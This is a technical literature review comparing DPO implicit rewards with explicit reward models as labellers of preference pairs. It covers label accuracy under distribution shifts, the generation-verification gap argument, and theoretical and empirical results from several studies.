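*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to an independent replication. Its system, SEA, also keeps a separate reward model, updates it on gold labels during training, and uses it to label extra pairs for the policy. The reward model is an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model. SEA uses disagreement between these networks to choose which responses to send for gold labels, since labels are most informative where the networks disagree. The task is summarising Reddit posts, and an existing reward model provides the gold labels.

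An ablation with a 1B policy isolates the effect of the silver labels. The policy performs better when it also trains on pairs labelled by the ensemble than when the ensemble is used only to choose which pairs get gold labels. This supports the main claim of D2PO on a more natural task and with a model eight times as large. The full system beat ordinary online training at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, but it combines silver labels with the active choice of pairs, so those results do not show how much the silver labels contribute at the larger sizes.

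Liu and colleagues did not test a self-discriminator either. Their closest comparison is with APL, an earlier method that uses the policy's own implicit reward to choose which pairs get a gold label. APL needed clearly fewer labels than ordinary online DPO at 1B but had almost no advantage at 6.9B, while SEA kept its lead. This is weak evidence that a separate model remains useful as policies grow. The two systems also differ in other ways, and APL uses the implicit reward to choose pairs, not to label them.

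One paper has rerun D2PO, but its results are hard to interpret. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) compares D2PO with online DPO labeled by PairRM, a ready-made ranking model with 0.4B parameters. After three rounds, D2PO reaches 22.03% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the PairRM version 22.19%, which the paper describes as competitive.

According to the text, D2PO ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the PairRM figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for Zephyr-7B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online DPO with PairRM scored 33.17%, and the untrained model scored 22.92%. If D2PO ran on Llama, it trailed online DPO with PairRM by 11 points and left the model slightly worse than it was before training. If it ran on Zephyr, the two methods tied, so even then a discriminator that needed its own training did no better than a small off-the-shelf ranker.

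Researchers have also used separate implicit-reward models in reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) updates such a model during training, using the policy's own attempts and a label for whether each attempt succeeded. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains one with a DPO-style objective and uses the policy's previous version as the reference. When a program can check the outcome, it can provide new gold labels for the discriminator at every training step, so neither design has to rely on silver labels to make up for a shortage of gold ones.

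The most direct challenge to separation is DICE, a method from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. The policy labels its own responses with its implicit reward, and the length-controlled win rate of a Zephyr-based model on AlpacaEval 2 rises by 8.02%. DICE adjusts the rewards so that responses do not win merely by being long. It also replays the human preference data from the policy's first round of DPO to keep the policy from relying too heavily on its own labels.

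## Does a DPO-trained model label less accurately than an explicit reward model?

Singhal and colleagues got about equally good policies from an explicit reward model and a separate DPO copy, but discriminators that lead to similar policies can still differ in how many pairs they label correctly. A fair test of accuracy trains both discriminators from the same starting model on the same pairs, then scores them on pairs that neither has seen. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, called this comparison "unstudied", but several groups have made it since. The explicit reward model is usually more accurate, by about three points on unfamiliar chat and summarisation data, though the DPO model does better on some other tests.

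### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO-trained models with explicit reward models, using three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena contain human preferences between chatbot responses, while UltraFeedback was labelled by GPT-4. They then measured label accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from the other two training datasets, Nectar (chat responses ranked by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers to questions from Reddit) and a set of summaries.

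For each kind of discriminator, Lin and colleagues tried several learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, along with several values of $\beta$ for DPO, and kept the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The explicit reward model did best with one pass, and the DPO model did best with two passes at a fifth of the reward model's learning rate.

Averaging their accuracies over the three training datasets gives the following, in percent:

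| Starting model | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

On familiar data, a DPO-trained model labels essentially as accurately as an explicit reward model, which was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues found that the DPO-trained model's implicit reward lost 3 points of accuracy on average on unfamiliar data, and 7 at most.

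This gap is small compared with the effect of the shift. Moving from familiar to unfamiliar data lowers the explicit reward model's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by about 13, although some of that drop may come from harder test sets. A developer who can collect gold labels on the kind of data they want to label therefore gains more from doing so than from switching between the implicit and explicit reward.

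Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset is also a poor guide to which discriminator will be more accurate on other datasets. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model on held-out HH-RLHF pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

The explicit reward model does not win on every dataset. For Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues break the results down into 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, and the implicit reward is ahead in four of them. Its largest lead is 1.3 points, while the explicit reward model's leads go up to 5. (The figure of over 90% probably counts each run's average over its five test sets, which hides such exceptions.)

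The table gives mixed evidence that the gap narrows as models grow. The gap falls from 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma model to 1.4 for the larger one, but it is 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which is about as large as the larger Gemma.

### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

Switching datasets changes the prompts and the responses together. Lin and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment with Gemma-2B.

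For a *prompt shift*, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of human labellers provided the preferences for both. For a *response shift*, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with ones from two 8B Llama 3 models, one already trained with several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's procedure. The explicit reward model was more accurate under both shifts.

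The response shift is the closer match to on-policy training, where it is mainly the responses that change.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), an earlier study of summarisation, also found DPO models less accurate than explicit reward models. Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, and trained DPO models alongside their explicit reward models as a check. They used Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters and four random seeds, and trained both kinds of model on the same 92,858 pairs in the same order. The explicit reward models reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% accuracy on the validation set. The DPO models scored lower at all three sizes and with all four seeds, though the paper charts the gap without stating how large it is.

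Huang and colleagues in effect measured accuracy under a response shift, because their validation summaries came from a much wider mix of models than their training summaries. The training pairs cover 47 different match-ups between summary-writing models, and the validation pairs cover 241. Their result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data.

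One weakness of the summarisation study is that it trained both kinds of model with the same learning rate and a single pass over the data. The search by Lin and colleagues suggests that this favours the explicit reward model. On Gemma-7B, the explicit reward model's accuracy stayed between 80.0% and 81.4% across the settings they tried. The DPO model's ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%, and its best result needed a second pass. Some of the gap in the summarisation study may therefore be due to tuning.

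### A larger gap, and a reversal on maths and code

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on six newer models with 1B to 8B parameters. Training was again on UltraFeedback. They tested on held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on maths and code problems. The accuracies, averaged over the six models, were:

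| Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the explicit reward model leads by more than 10 points on familiar data. In those by Lin and colleagues, the implicit reward's average accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was at most 2.7 points lower, depending on the starting model. The two studies used different starting models and may have used different training recipes. Razin and colleagues tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$, with similar results, so those two settings don't obviously explain the difference. The gap on familiar data could be anywhere from zero to more than 10 points, depending on details nobody has identified yet.

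The last row is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, because the implicit reward scores almost 10 points higher. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B models on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of maths and code and overlaps with the data Razin and colleagues used. When trained on UltraFeedback, their implicit reward scored 71.7%, nearly the same as the 72.0% in the table, but their explicit reward model scored 83.0%, about 21 points higher than the explicit average in the table.

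The two studies agree about the implicit reward and disagree about the explicit one. The training data seems to matter a great deal. In the Gemma-2B experiments, the explicit reward model's reasoning score was 83.0% after training on UltraFeedback, 70.3% after HH-RLHF and 62.0% after Chatbot Arena, where the implicit reward scored higher, at 73.6%. Chat preferences contain little information about whether a proof is valid or a program runs, so an explicit reward model trained on them may or may not learn something useful for those tasks. The next section discusses why the two formulas respond differently to different shifts.

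### A 13B comparison that favours the implicit reward

The largest models in any of these same-data comparisons have 13B parameters, and there the implicit reward came out ahead. *RM-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model notices small errors and whether it can be distracted by length and formatting. It includes a comparison between explicit reward models and DPO models from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study that used the same 13B Tulu 2 model as the starting point for both. The table gives average accuracy on the benchmark in percent, by training dataset:

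| Discriminator | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| DPO model, with reference | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| DPO model, without reference | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward leads on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. The explicit reward model's advantage may disappear in larger models, but the choice of benchmark could explain the result equally well. The benchmark averages over chat, safety, maths and code, so half of the score comes from the two areas where Razin and colleagues also found the implicit reward ahead. All the scores are also low, and the explicit reward model trained on Chatbot Arena scores barely above chance.

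The bottom row shows accuracy without the reference model, when the score is just the log-probability of the response. Accuracy drops by 6 to 14 points, which puts the DPO model behind the explicit reward model on every dataset. *RewardBench* also found clear drops without the reference model, and when it substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about chance. Some developers release a DPO-trained model without saying which checkpoint it started from, so outsiders can't compute its implicit reward properly.

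### Why leaderboard gaps are larger

Benchmarks of published models often show a much wider gap. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward-model configurations on how well they match responses to what a user asked for. Each test item has four responses in different styles, and prompts written so that one response fits best. For instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. They report accuracy on pairs and how often a model ranks the right response first among the four, where guessing would give 25%.

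| Model | Type | Starting model family | Pairs correct (%) | Best of four correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | Qwen3 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | Llama 3.1 | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | Llama 3.1 | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | Llama 3.1 | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | Mistral | 50.0 | 25.2 |

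The best explicit reward model beats the Tulu DPO model by almost 15 points on pairs. Very little of that gap can safely be attributed to the scoring formula, because the models come from different families and learned from different preference data. The Skywork developers also built their model specifically to score responses and spent much of their effort selecting the training pairs, whereas the Tulu DPO model is a chatbot whose implicit reward is a by-product.

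The explicit reward models in the table differ from one another by even more. RM-Mistral-7B uses the same kind of output layer as the Skywork models but scores 20 points lower than the best of them, exactly at chance. If differences in data and starting models can produce a 20-point gap between discriminators with the same formula, they can also produce a 15-point gap between discriminators with different formulas.

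The two Tulu models are more closely matched because they share a backbone, and the explicit reward model scores 7.3 points higher. Zhou and Li treat this as a direct comparison and conclude that explicit reward heads work better. But they don't say whether the two models were trained on the same pairs, so differences in training data could explain some or all of the gap. The result agrees with most of the controlled studies about which discriminator is better, but we can't use it to measure how much better.

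### What the gap did to a trained policy

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the more accurate discriminator gives a better policy. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO and used the result as the starting policy. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt in a new collection, and the discriminator scored them. The policy then trained with DPO on pairs made up of the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

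One run used an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback as the discriminator, and the other used the implicit reward of the starting policy. Neither discriminator changed during the run. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent:

| Discriminator | Before any DPO | After plain DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
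| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit reward model's labels added 3.8 points over plain DPO, and the implicit reward's labels added 1.0. In both cases, almost all of the improvement came in the first round.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit reward model's better accuracy on unfamiliar data. They may be right, but they did not measure how accurately either discriminator labelled the policy's responses, and the result has another possible explanation. In round 1, the model that writes the responses also supplies the implicit reward, so the labels can't contradict that model's preferences, whereas a separate discriminator's labels can. Some of the final 2.7-point difference may therefore come from labelling with a separate model, and would remain even if the two discriminators were equally accurate. The evidence is also thin because the experiment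 covers one 2B model and reports a single win rate per round, with no measure of how much the results vary between runs.

The near-tie in the D2PO experiments is compatible with this result, because Singhal and colleagues kept updating both discriminators with new gold labels, while the discriminators here were frozen.

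## Why do implicit and explicit rewards generalise differently?

An explicit reward model is usually about three points more accurate on unfamiliar chat data than a DPO-trained model with the same starting weights, training pairs and loss, but it is less accurate on some maths and code tests. One explanation is that the DPO-trained model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Another is that its score depends too heavily on the exact words of a response. The second explanation fits the evidence on label accuracy better, but it doesn't account for the maths and code results.

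### The argument that judging is easier than generating

Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Researchers call this difference a *generation-verification gap*.

Several groups have found that a policy improves when a reward model labels extra preference pairs for it. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this is because a discriminator usually generalises better than a generator, but they don't test this. Their own policy scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on pairs labelled by an explicit reward model, compared with 22.5% for plain DPO. However, it also trained on fresh responses, which could explain the gain.

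*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument in full, starting from the puzzle of why labelling new responses from the policy with a reward model would achieve anything that DPO on the original preference dataset couldn't. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset it was trained on, and sampling new responses adds none. The paper proves that the two procedures give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores and training finds the optimum.

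Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same data and starting model throughout. Policies trained on fresh responses labelled by an explicit reward model beat policies trained on the original pairs by 10 to 12 points of win rate. The lead stayed about the same when they cut the amount of preference data.

One explanation is that a scoring rule can be simple even when the best policy is complicated. In a maze, a scorer only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the rule from a dataset too small to teach the policy directly.

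An explicit reward model scores a finished response, whereas a DPO-trained model has to divide its implicit reward among the tokens. The right share for each token depends on everything that could follow it, which makes it what reinforcement learning researchers call a Q-function. An accurate Q-function also determines which token the model should write next, so on this argument learning the implicit reward is as hard as learning to generate.

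Swamy and colleagues found the predicted accuracy gap. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, an explicit reward model was the most accurate. A model that scores responses by their summed log-probabilities and trains without a reference model came second, and an ordinary DPO model came last.

If the advantage of fresh, labelled responses comes from a generation-verification gap, it should vanish on tasks without one. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the task was to write two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the extra round of training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the gold score was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the response in the right order. A scorer for this task has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. The extra round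 gave no improvement on this task.

Both results support the argument's explanation of why some policies turn out better than others. They are weaker evidence about discriminators, because neither experiment compared the label accuracy of implicit and explicit rewards.

### A model can verify answers that it cannot produce

Razin and colleagues reject the step from scoring to generating. Take a task where every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a scorer a *verifier with margin* $\delta$ if it puts every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even if its model's chance of producing a correct response is no higher than

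$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

The proof constructs the model from the reference model by multiplying the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling shifts all implicit rewards for a given prompt by the same amount, so the implicit reward of every correct response is exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one. It can only lower probabilities, so no correct response's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

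Correct ranking requires only a positive margin. If the margin $\delta$ equals $\beta$ for every pair, the new model's odds of producing a correct answer are about 2.7 times the reference's. So if the reference finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model can rank every pair correctly and still find one less than three times in a billion.

A verifier with margin $\delta$ must raise the odds of a correct answer by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, because every correct response gains at least that much relative to every incorrect one. For $\delta = 20\beta$ this is a factor of nearly 500 million, which would make a fairly good generator out of one that almost never answers correctly. Preference training increases margins, so the theorem alone isn't enough to predict what a trained model will do. But a preference dataset contains only a few of the possible incorrect responses,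 and the model can learn to rank the pairs well by moving probability from those to other incorrect responses, without learning to answer correctly.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network, and none exists unless P = NP. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed such a route, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't. They trained Pythia-1B as both kinds of discriminator on 1,000 pairs and tested it on 200 more:

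| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct routes generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The two differ in test accuracy by only two or three pairs, so they are effectively tied. The DPO-trained model wrote one answer for each of the 1,200 networks and got none right. It might occasionally succeed with more attempts per network, but it is clearly far better at judging answers than at writing them. Other network sizes, learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

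The task suits a score that builds up token by token. An order of points fails if any two consecutive points aren't linked, and a model can check each link as it reads. Many qualities of a chat response, such as whether its conclusion follows from the rest, are harder to split into such checks. The experiment therefore shows that an implicit reward can verify without generating, but not that it does so equally well on every task.

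### What survives of the argument

A model does not need to learn to write good responses before it can rank them, so the strong version of the argument from generation-verification gaps is wrong. Razin and colleagues accept that these gaps may still explain why policies trained with DPO often end up worse than policies trained against a reward model. They object only to using the gaps to explain label accuracy.

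Even for policies, there is a rival explanation that doesn't depend on judging being easier than generating. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) considers the case where the model can't represent the ideal policy. Reinforcement learning with a correct reward model still finds the best representable policy, while DPO can settle on a worse one, and sampling fresh responses doesn't fix this.

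An implicit reward may still need more labelled pairs than an explicit reward model to become equally accurate. The theorem concerns what an implicit reward can represent, not how much data it takes to learn it. The Hamiltonian experiment suggests that the difference in data can be negligible, but it covers only one artificial task. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a case where the explicit model does need less data, though Razin and colleagues note that the case relies on unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular reward.

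The rebuttal also leaves untouched the everyday observation that a model can often choose between two of its own responses better than it can write one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines the generation-verification gap in this sense, as the improvement in average quality when a judge picks one of two responses, compared with picking at random. If the responses differ in quality by $|\Delta|$ and the judge picks the better one with probability $q$, the gain on that pair is

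$$|\Delta|\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If two responses differ in quality by 0.4 and the judge picks the better one 80% of the time, the gain is 0.12. The average gain is positive if the policy's responses vary in quality and the judge tends to rank them correctly, especially when the difference is large. An implicit reward can meet both conditions, so this kind of gap is not a reason to prefer an explicit reward model.

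### How one update changes the score of a new response

Razin and colleagues begin their own explanation by asking how a single training step on one pair, with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, changes a discriminator's score for some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$.

To simplify the algebra, the analysis assumes that training changes only the network's last layer, so the internal states that the network computes from a text stay fixed.

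For an explicit reward model, the last layer is the list of weights $u$ in the score $\langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$u + \eta g \,\big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big),$$

where $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$ is large when the model had the pair in the wrong order. The score of the new response therefore changes by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta g \,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle.$$

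The score of a new response rises if its internal state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The words affect the score only through the internal state. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar internal states, so the update can raise the score of a response that shares no words with the chosen one.

For an implicit reward, the last layer is a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the current internal state and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. Raising the probability of one token therefore leaves less for the others.

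When the model predicts a token $b$ of the chosen response, its internal state is $h$ and it gives each possible token $v$ a probability $q(v)$. The update moves the row for $b$ towards $h$ and the row for every other token $v$ away from $h$, in proportion to $q(v)$.

Now consider a token $a$ of the new response, where the internal state is $h'$ and the model's probabilities are $p(v)$. To a first approximation, the update to $b$ changes the implicit reward of $a$ by $\eta g \beta^2 \rho \, \langle h', h \rangle$, with

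$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

The total change is the sum of this quantity over every pairing of a token from the new response with a token from the chosen response, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Each term still contains the similarity of internal states, $\langle h', h \rangle$, but now multiplied by $\rho$, which is positive when the two tokens are identical and can be negative when they differ. When $\rho$ is negative, greater similarity in meaning lowers the score.

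A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model is about to answer a question in the affirmative, and that in both the training text and the new text it gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.45 each. The remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over other tokens. The last term of $\rho$ is then about $0.45^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.405$. Suppose the chosen response contained "yes":

- If the new response also says "yes", $\rho = 1 - 0.45 - 0.45 + 0.405 \approx 0.5$, so its score rises.
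- If the new response says "sure", $\rho = 0 - 0.45 - 0.45 + 0.405 \approx -0.5$, so its score falls by about as much.

Two words that mean the same thing in a given context compete for the same probability, so raising the implicit reward of one can lower that of the other. With rejected responses, pushing down "no" frees probability for "nope", so the implicit reward of a bad response can rise when training penalises a paraphrase of it. An explicit reward model would probably move the rewards of both synonyms in the same direction, since its internal states for them are likely to be close.

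In real training, the internal states change too, which adds terms that are harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the weights in their experiments to see whether the effect persisted.

### Tokens that never appeared in training

Razin and colleagues prove a second theorem for an extreme case, where the effect is starkest. They again hold the internal states fixed, and every training response is a single token. They assume that both kinds of discriminator can rank the whole training set correctly, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the reference is the model's own starting point. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

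Under these conditions, both discriminators eventually fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit reward scores exactly 50% on the test pairs no matter how long training lasts. Each training pair changes only the rows for its own two tokens, so the rows for unseen tokens stay the same. Two unseen tokens therefore keep the same relative probability as under the reference model, and their implicit rewards remain tied.

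The explicit reward model uses the same weights $u$ for all responses, rather than a separate row for each token. Training turns these weights towards the direction that separates chosen from rejected internal states by the widest margin. Eventually, the reward model correctly ranks at least every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. That could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on how well the underlying model's internal states are organised by meaning.

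The problem is less severe for ordinary text than the theorem implies, because a new response nearly always consists of familiar tokens. The theorem also applies only to new responses. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses appeared in training.

One-token responses are also where the two explanations differ most clearly. Swamy and colleagues argue that generating a single token is as hard as scoring it, because there is nothing to plan. On their account the accuracy gap should close, yet the theorem shows that it can be as wide as possible. Their two-word summaries come close to this case, but that experiment measured win rates, not how accurately an implicit reward would have labelled the summaries. Measuring that accuracy on two test sets, one of words that were common in training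 and one of words that were absent, would be a fairly easy way to compare the two accounts.

### A test with paraphrased agreement

Razin and colleagues next tried simple paraphrases on real language models. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. The four chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". After training on 80 prompts, the discriminators ranked new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

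| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The figures are averages over four models of 1B to 1.5B parameters and three random seeds. An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned a pattern that reliably put the paraphrases in the wrong order, as expected from the negative values of $\rho$.

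The choice of wording may have made the result more extreme. Two of the four rejected responses in the training data begin with "My", and so do both of the paraphrased responses that should win. An implicit reward that had learned to penalise an opening "My" would therefore score the correct responses lower. It would still be relying on surface wording, so this supports the explanation. But with only two paraphrases on each side, the experiment can't show that implicit rewards usually reverse their ranking on reworded text. With less misleading overlap, their accuracy might only fall to chance.

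### Tests on ordinary preference data

The tests on six models with 1B to 8B parameters are more realistic. In these, Razin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a *token-level shift*, responses have a similar meaning to those in training but different wording. In a *domain shift*, the subject changes, for instance from general chat to maths. Besides the discriminators trained on UltraFeedback, they trained a second set on RewardMATH, which contains preferences between solutions to maths problems. The accuracies on individual test sets, averaged over the six models, were:

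| Training data | Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
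| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit reward model outperforms the implicit reward on every token-level test. The difference is most striking after training on RewardMATH. Both discriminators are equally accurate on held-out problems from that dataset, but on RewardBench maths problems, which come from another source, the explicit model stays near 99% while the implicit reward drops to chance. The implicit reward scored 73.7% on the same RewardBench test after training on chat data, so training on maths preferences evidently taught it something about the wording of RewardMATH that was useless on RewardBench.

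The chat results fit the explanation less well. If implicit rewards are especially sensitive to wording, paraphrasing should hurt them more than it hurts explicit reward models. But it lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, 6.7 points for the implicit reward and 6.5 for the explicit one. Translation into French lowered the explicit model's accuracy more, by 10.7 points against 3.0. The accuracy gap between the two was already more than 10 points on the original held-out pairs, and rewording didn't widen it.

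Razin and colleagues reply that the held-out pairs already involve a token-level shift, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but differ in wording. This is reasonable, and their training set-up may have magnified the effect. They trained on only 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five passes, by which point both discriminators ranked more than 99% of them correctly. So few pairs cover only a small part of the ways to phrase a good answer, and repeated passes encourage a model to memorise the phrasing it has seen. Lin and colleagues, who found almost no gap on familiar data, got their best results with one or two passes. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference between the studies, but repeating the experiment with more pairs and fewer passes would do so.

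Two other differences between the discriminators could have caused the gap. An implicit reward uses the internal state at every token, while an explicit reward model uses only the last token's. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models that used the average of all the internal states, and implicit rewards that had no reference model, and the pattern stayed the same. The reference model may still make a small difference, since Swamy and colleagues got higher accuracy when they trained without one.

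Some reward models score a response by the probability of the token "Yes". They rely on token probabilities, as implicit rewards do, but behaved much like the explicit reward model, with 66.7% on paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs and 91.8% on RewardBench maths after training on RewardMATH. The weakness of implicit rewards therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

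### Why the result reverses when the subject changes

When the subject changes between training and testing, the implicit reward does as well as the explicit one or better. It does better on two test sets, RewardBench maths and RewardBench code. On chat data after maths training, the two score similarly, but both are slightly worse than guessing.

The explanation based on wording accounts for part of this. An explicit reward model generalises by applying a learned direction, so its advantage should shrink as the subject moves away from the training data. But that predicts only a tie, and doesn't explain why an implicit reward trained on chat reaches 73.7% on maths while the explicit model stays at chance. Razin and colleagues leave this open and expect other factors to be involved.

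### What this predicts for the policy's own responses

The change in a policy's responses during training is closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift, so an explicit reward model should label on-policy responses more accurately than an implicit reward trained on the same pairs. Consistent with this prediction, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model was more accurate when only the responses changed.

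Swamy and colleagues come closest to testing it directly. They sampled several summaries per post from a policy, had each discriminator pick the best, and measured how often that summary beat a comparison summary. As the number of samples grew, the explicit reward model's picks did best and the DPO model's did worst. This held for samples from both the starting policy and a DPO-trained one. A DPO-trained policy could still improve its output by using its implicit reward to choose among its own samples, but the explicit model chose significantly better. The result fits either explanation of the gap, so it supports the practical prediction more than the theory behind it.

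If unfamiliar wording is the problem, gold labels on the policy's current responses should help an implicit reward, because they cover the tokens it now has to score. That may be why a regularly updated DPO copy trained policies about as well as an explicit reward model in the D2PO experiments. But an implicit reward might need many such labels, because it has to learn about different wordings more or less separately. An explicit reward model has one set of output weights for all responses, so a few labels can change how it ranks everything. This difference would fit the D2PO adaptation test, in which the explicit model adapted to new labels much faster than the DPO copy.

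Training on the policy's own responses can help other discriminators too. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares LLM judges for training a 1.7B-parameter policy on maths. A judge trained on that policy's responses led to a better policy than judges trained on responses from a weaker Llama model or a stronger Qwen model. Either the policy's wording or its characteristic mistakes could explain this result.

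The prediction doesn't extend to new subjects. A developer who trains a discriminator on chat preferences and then uses it to label maths or code has no good reason to expect the explicit reward model to be more accurate than the implicit one, and should test both on a sample of gold-labelled pairs from the new subject.

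## What happens when a model labels its own training data over several rounds?

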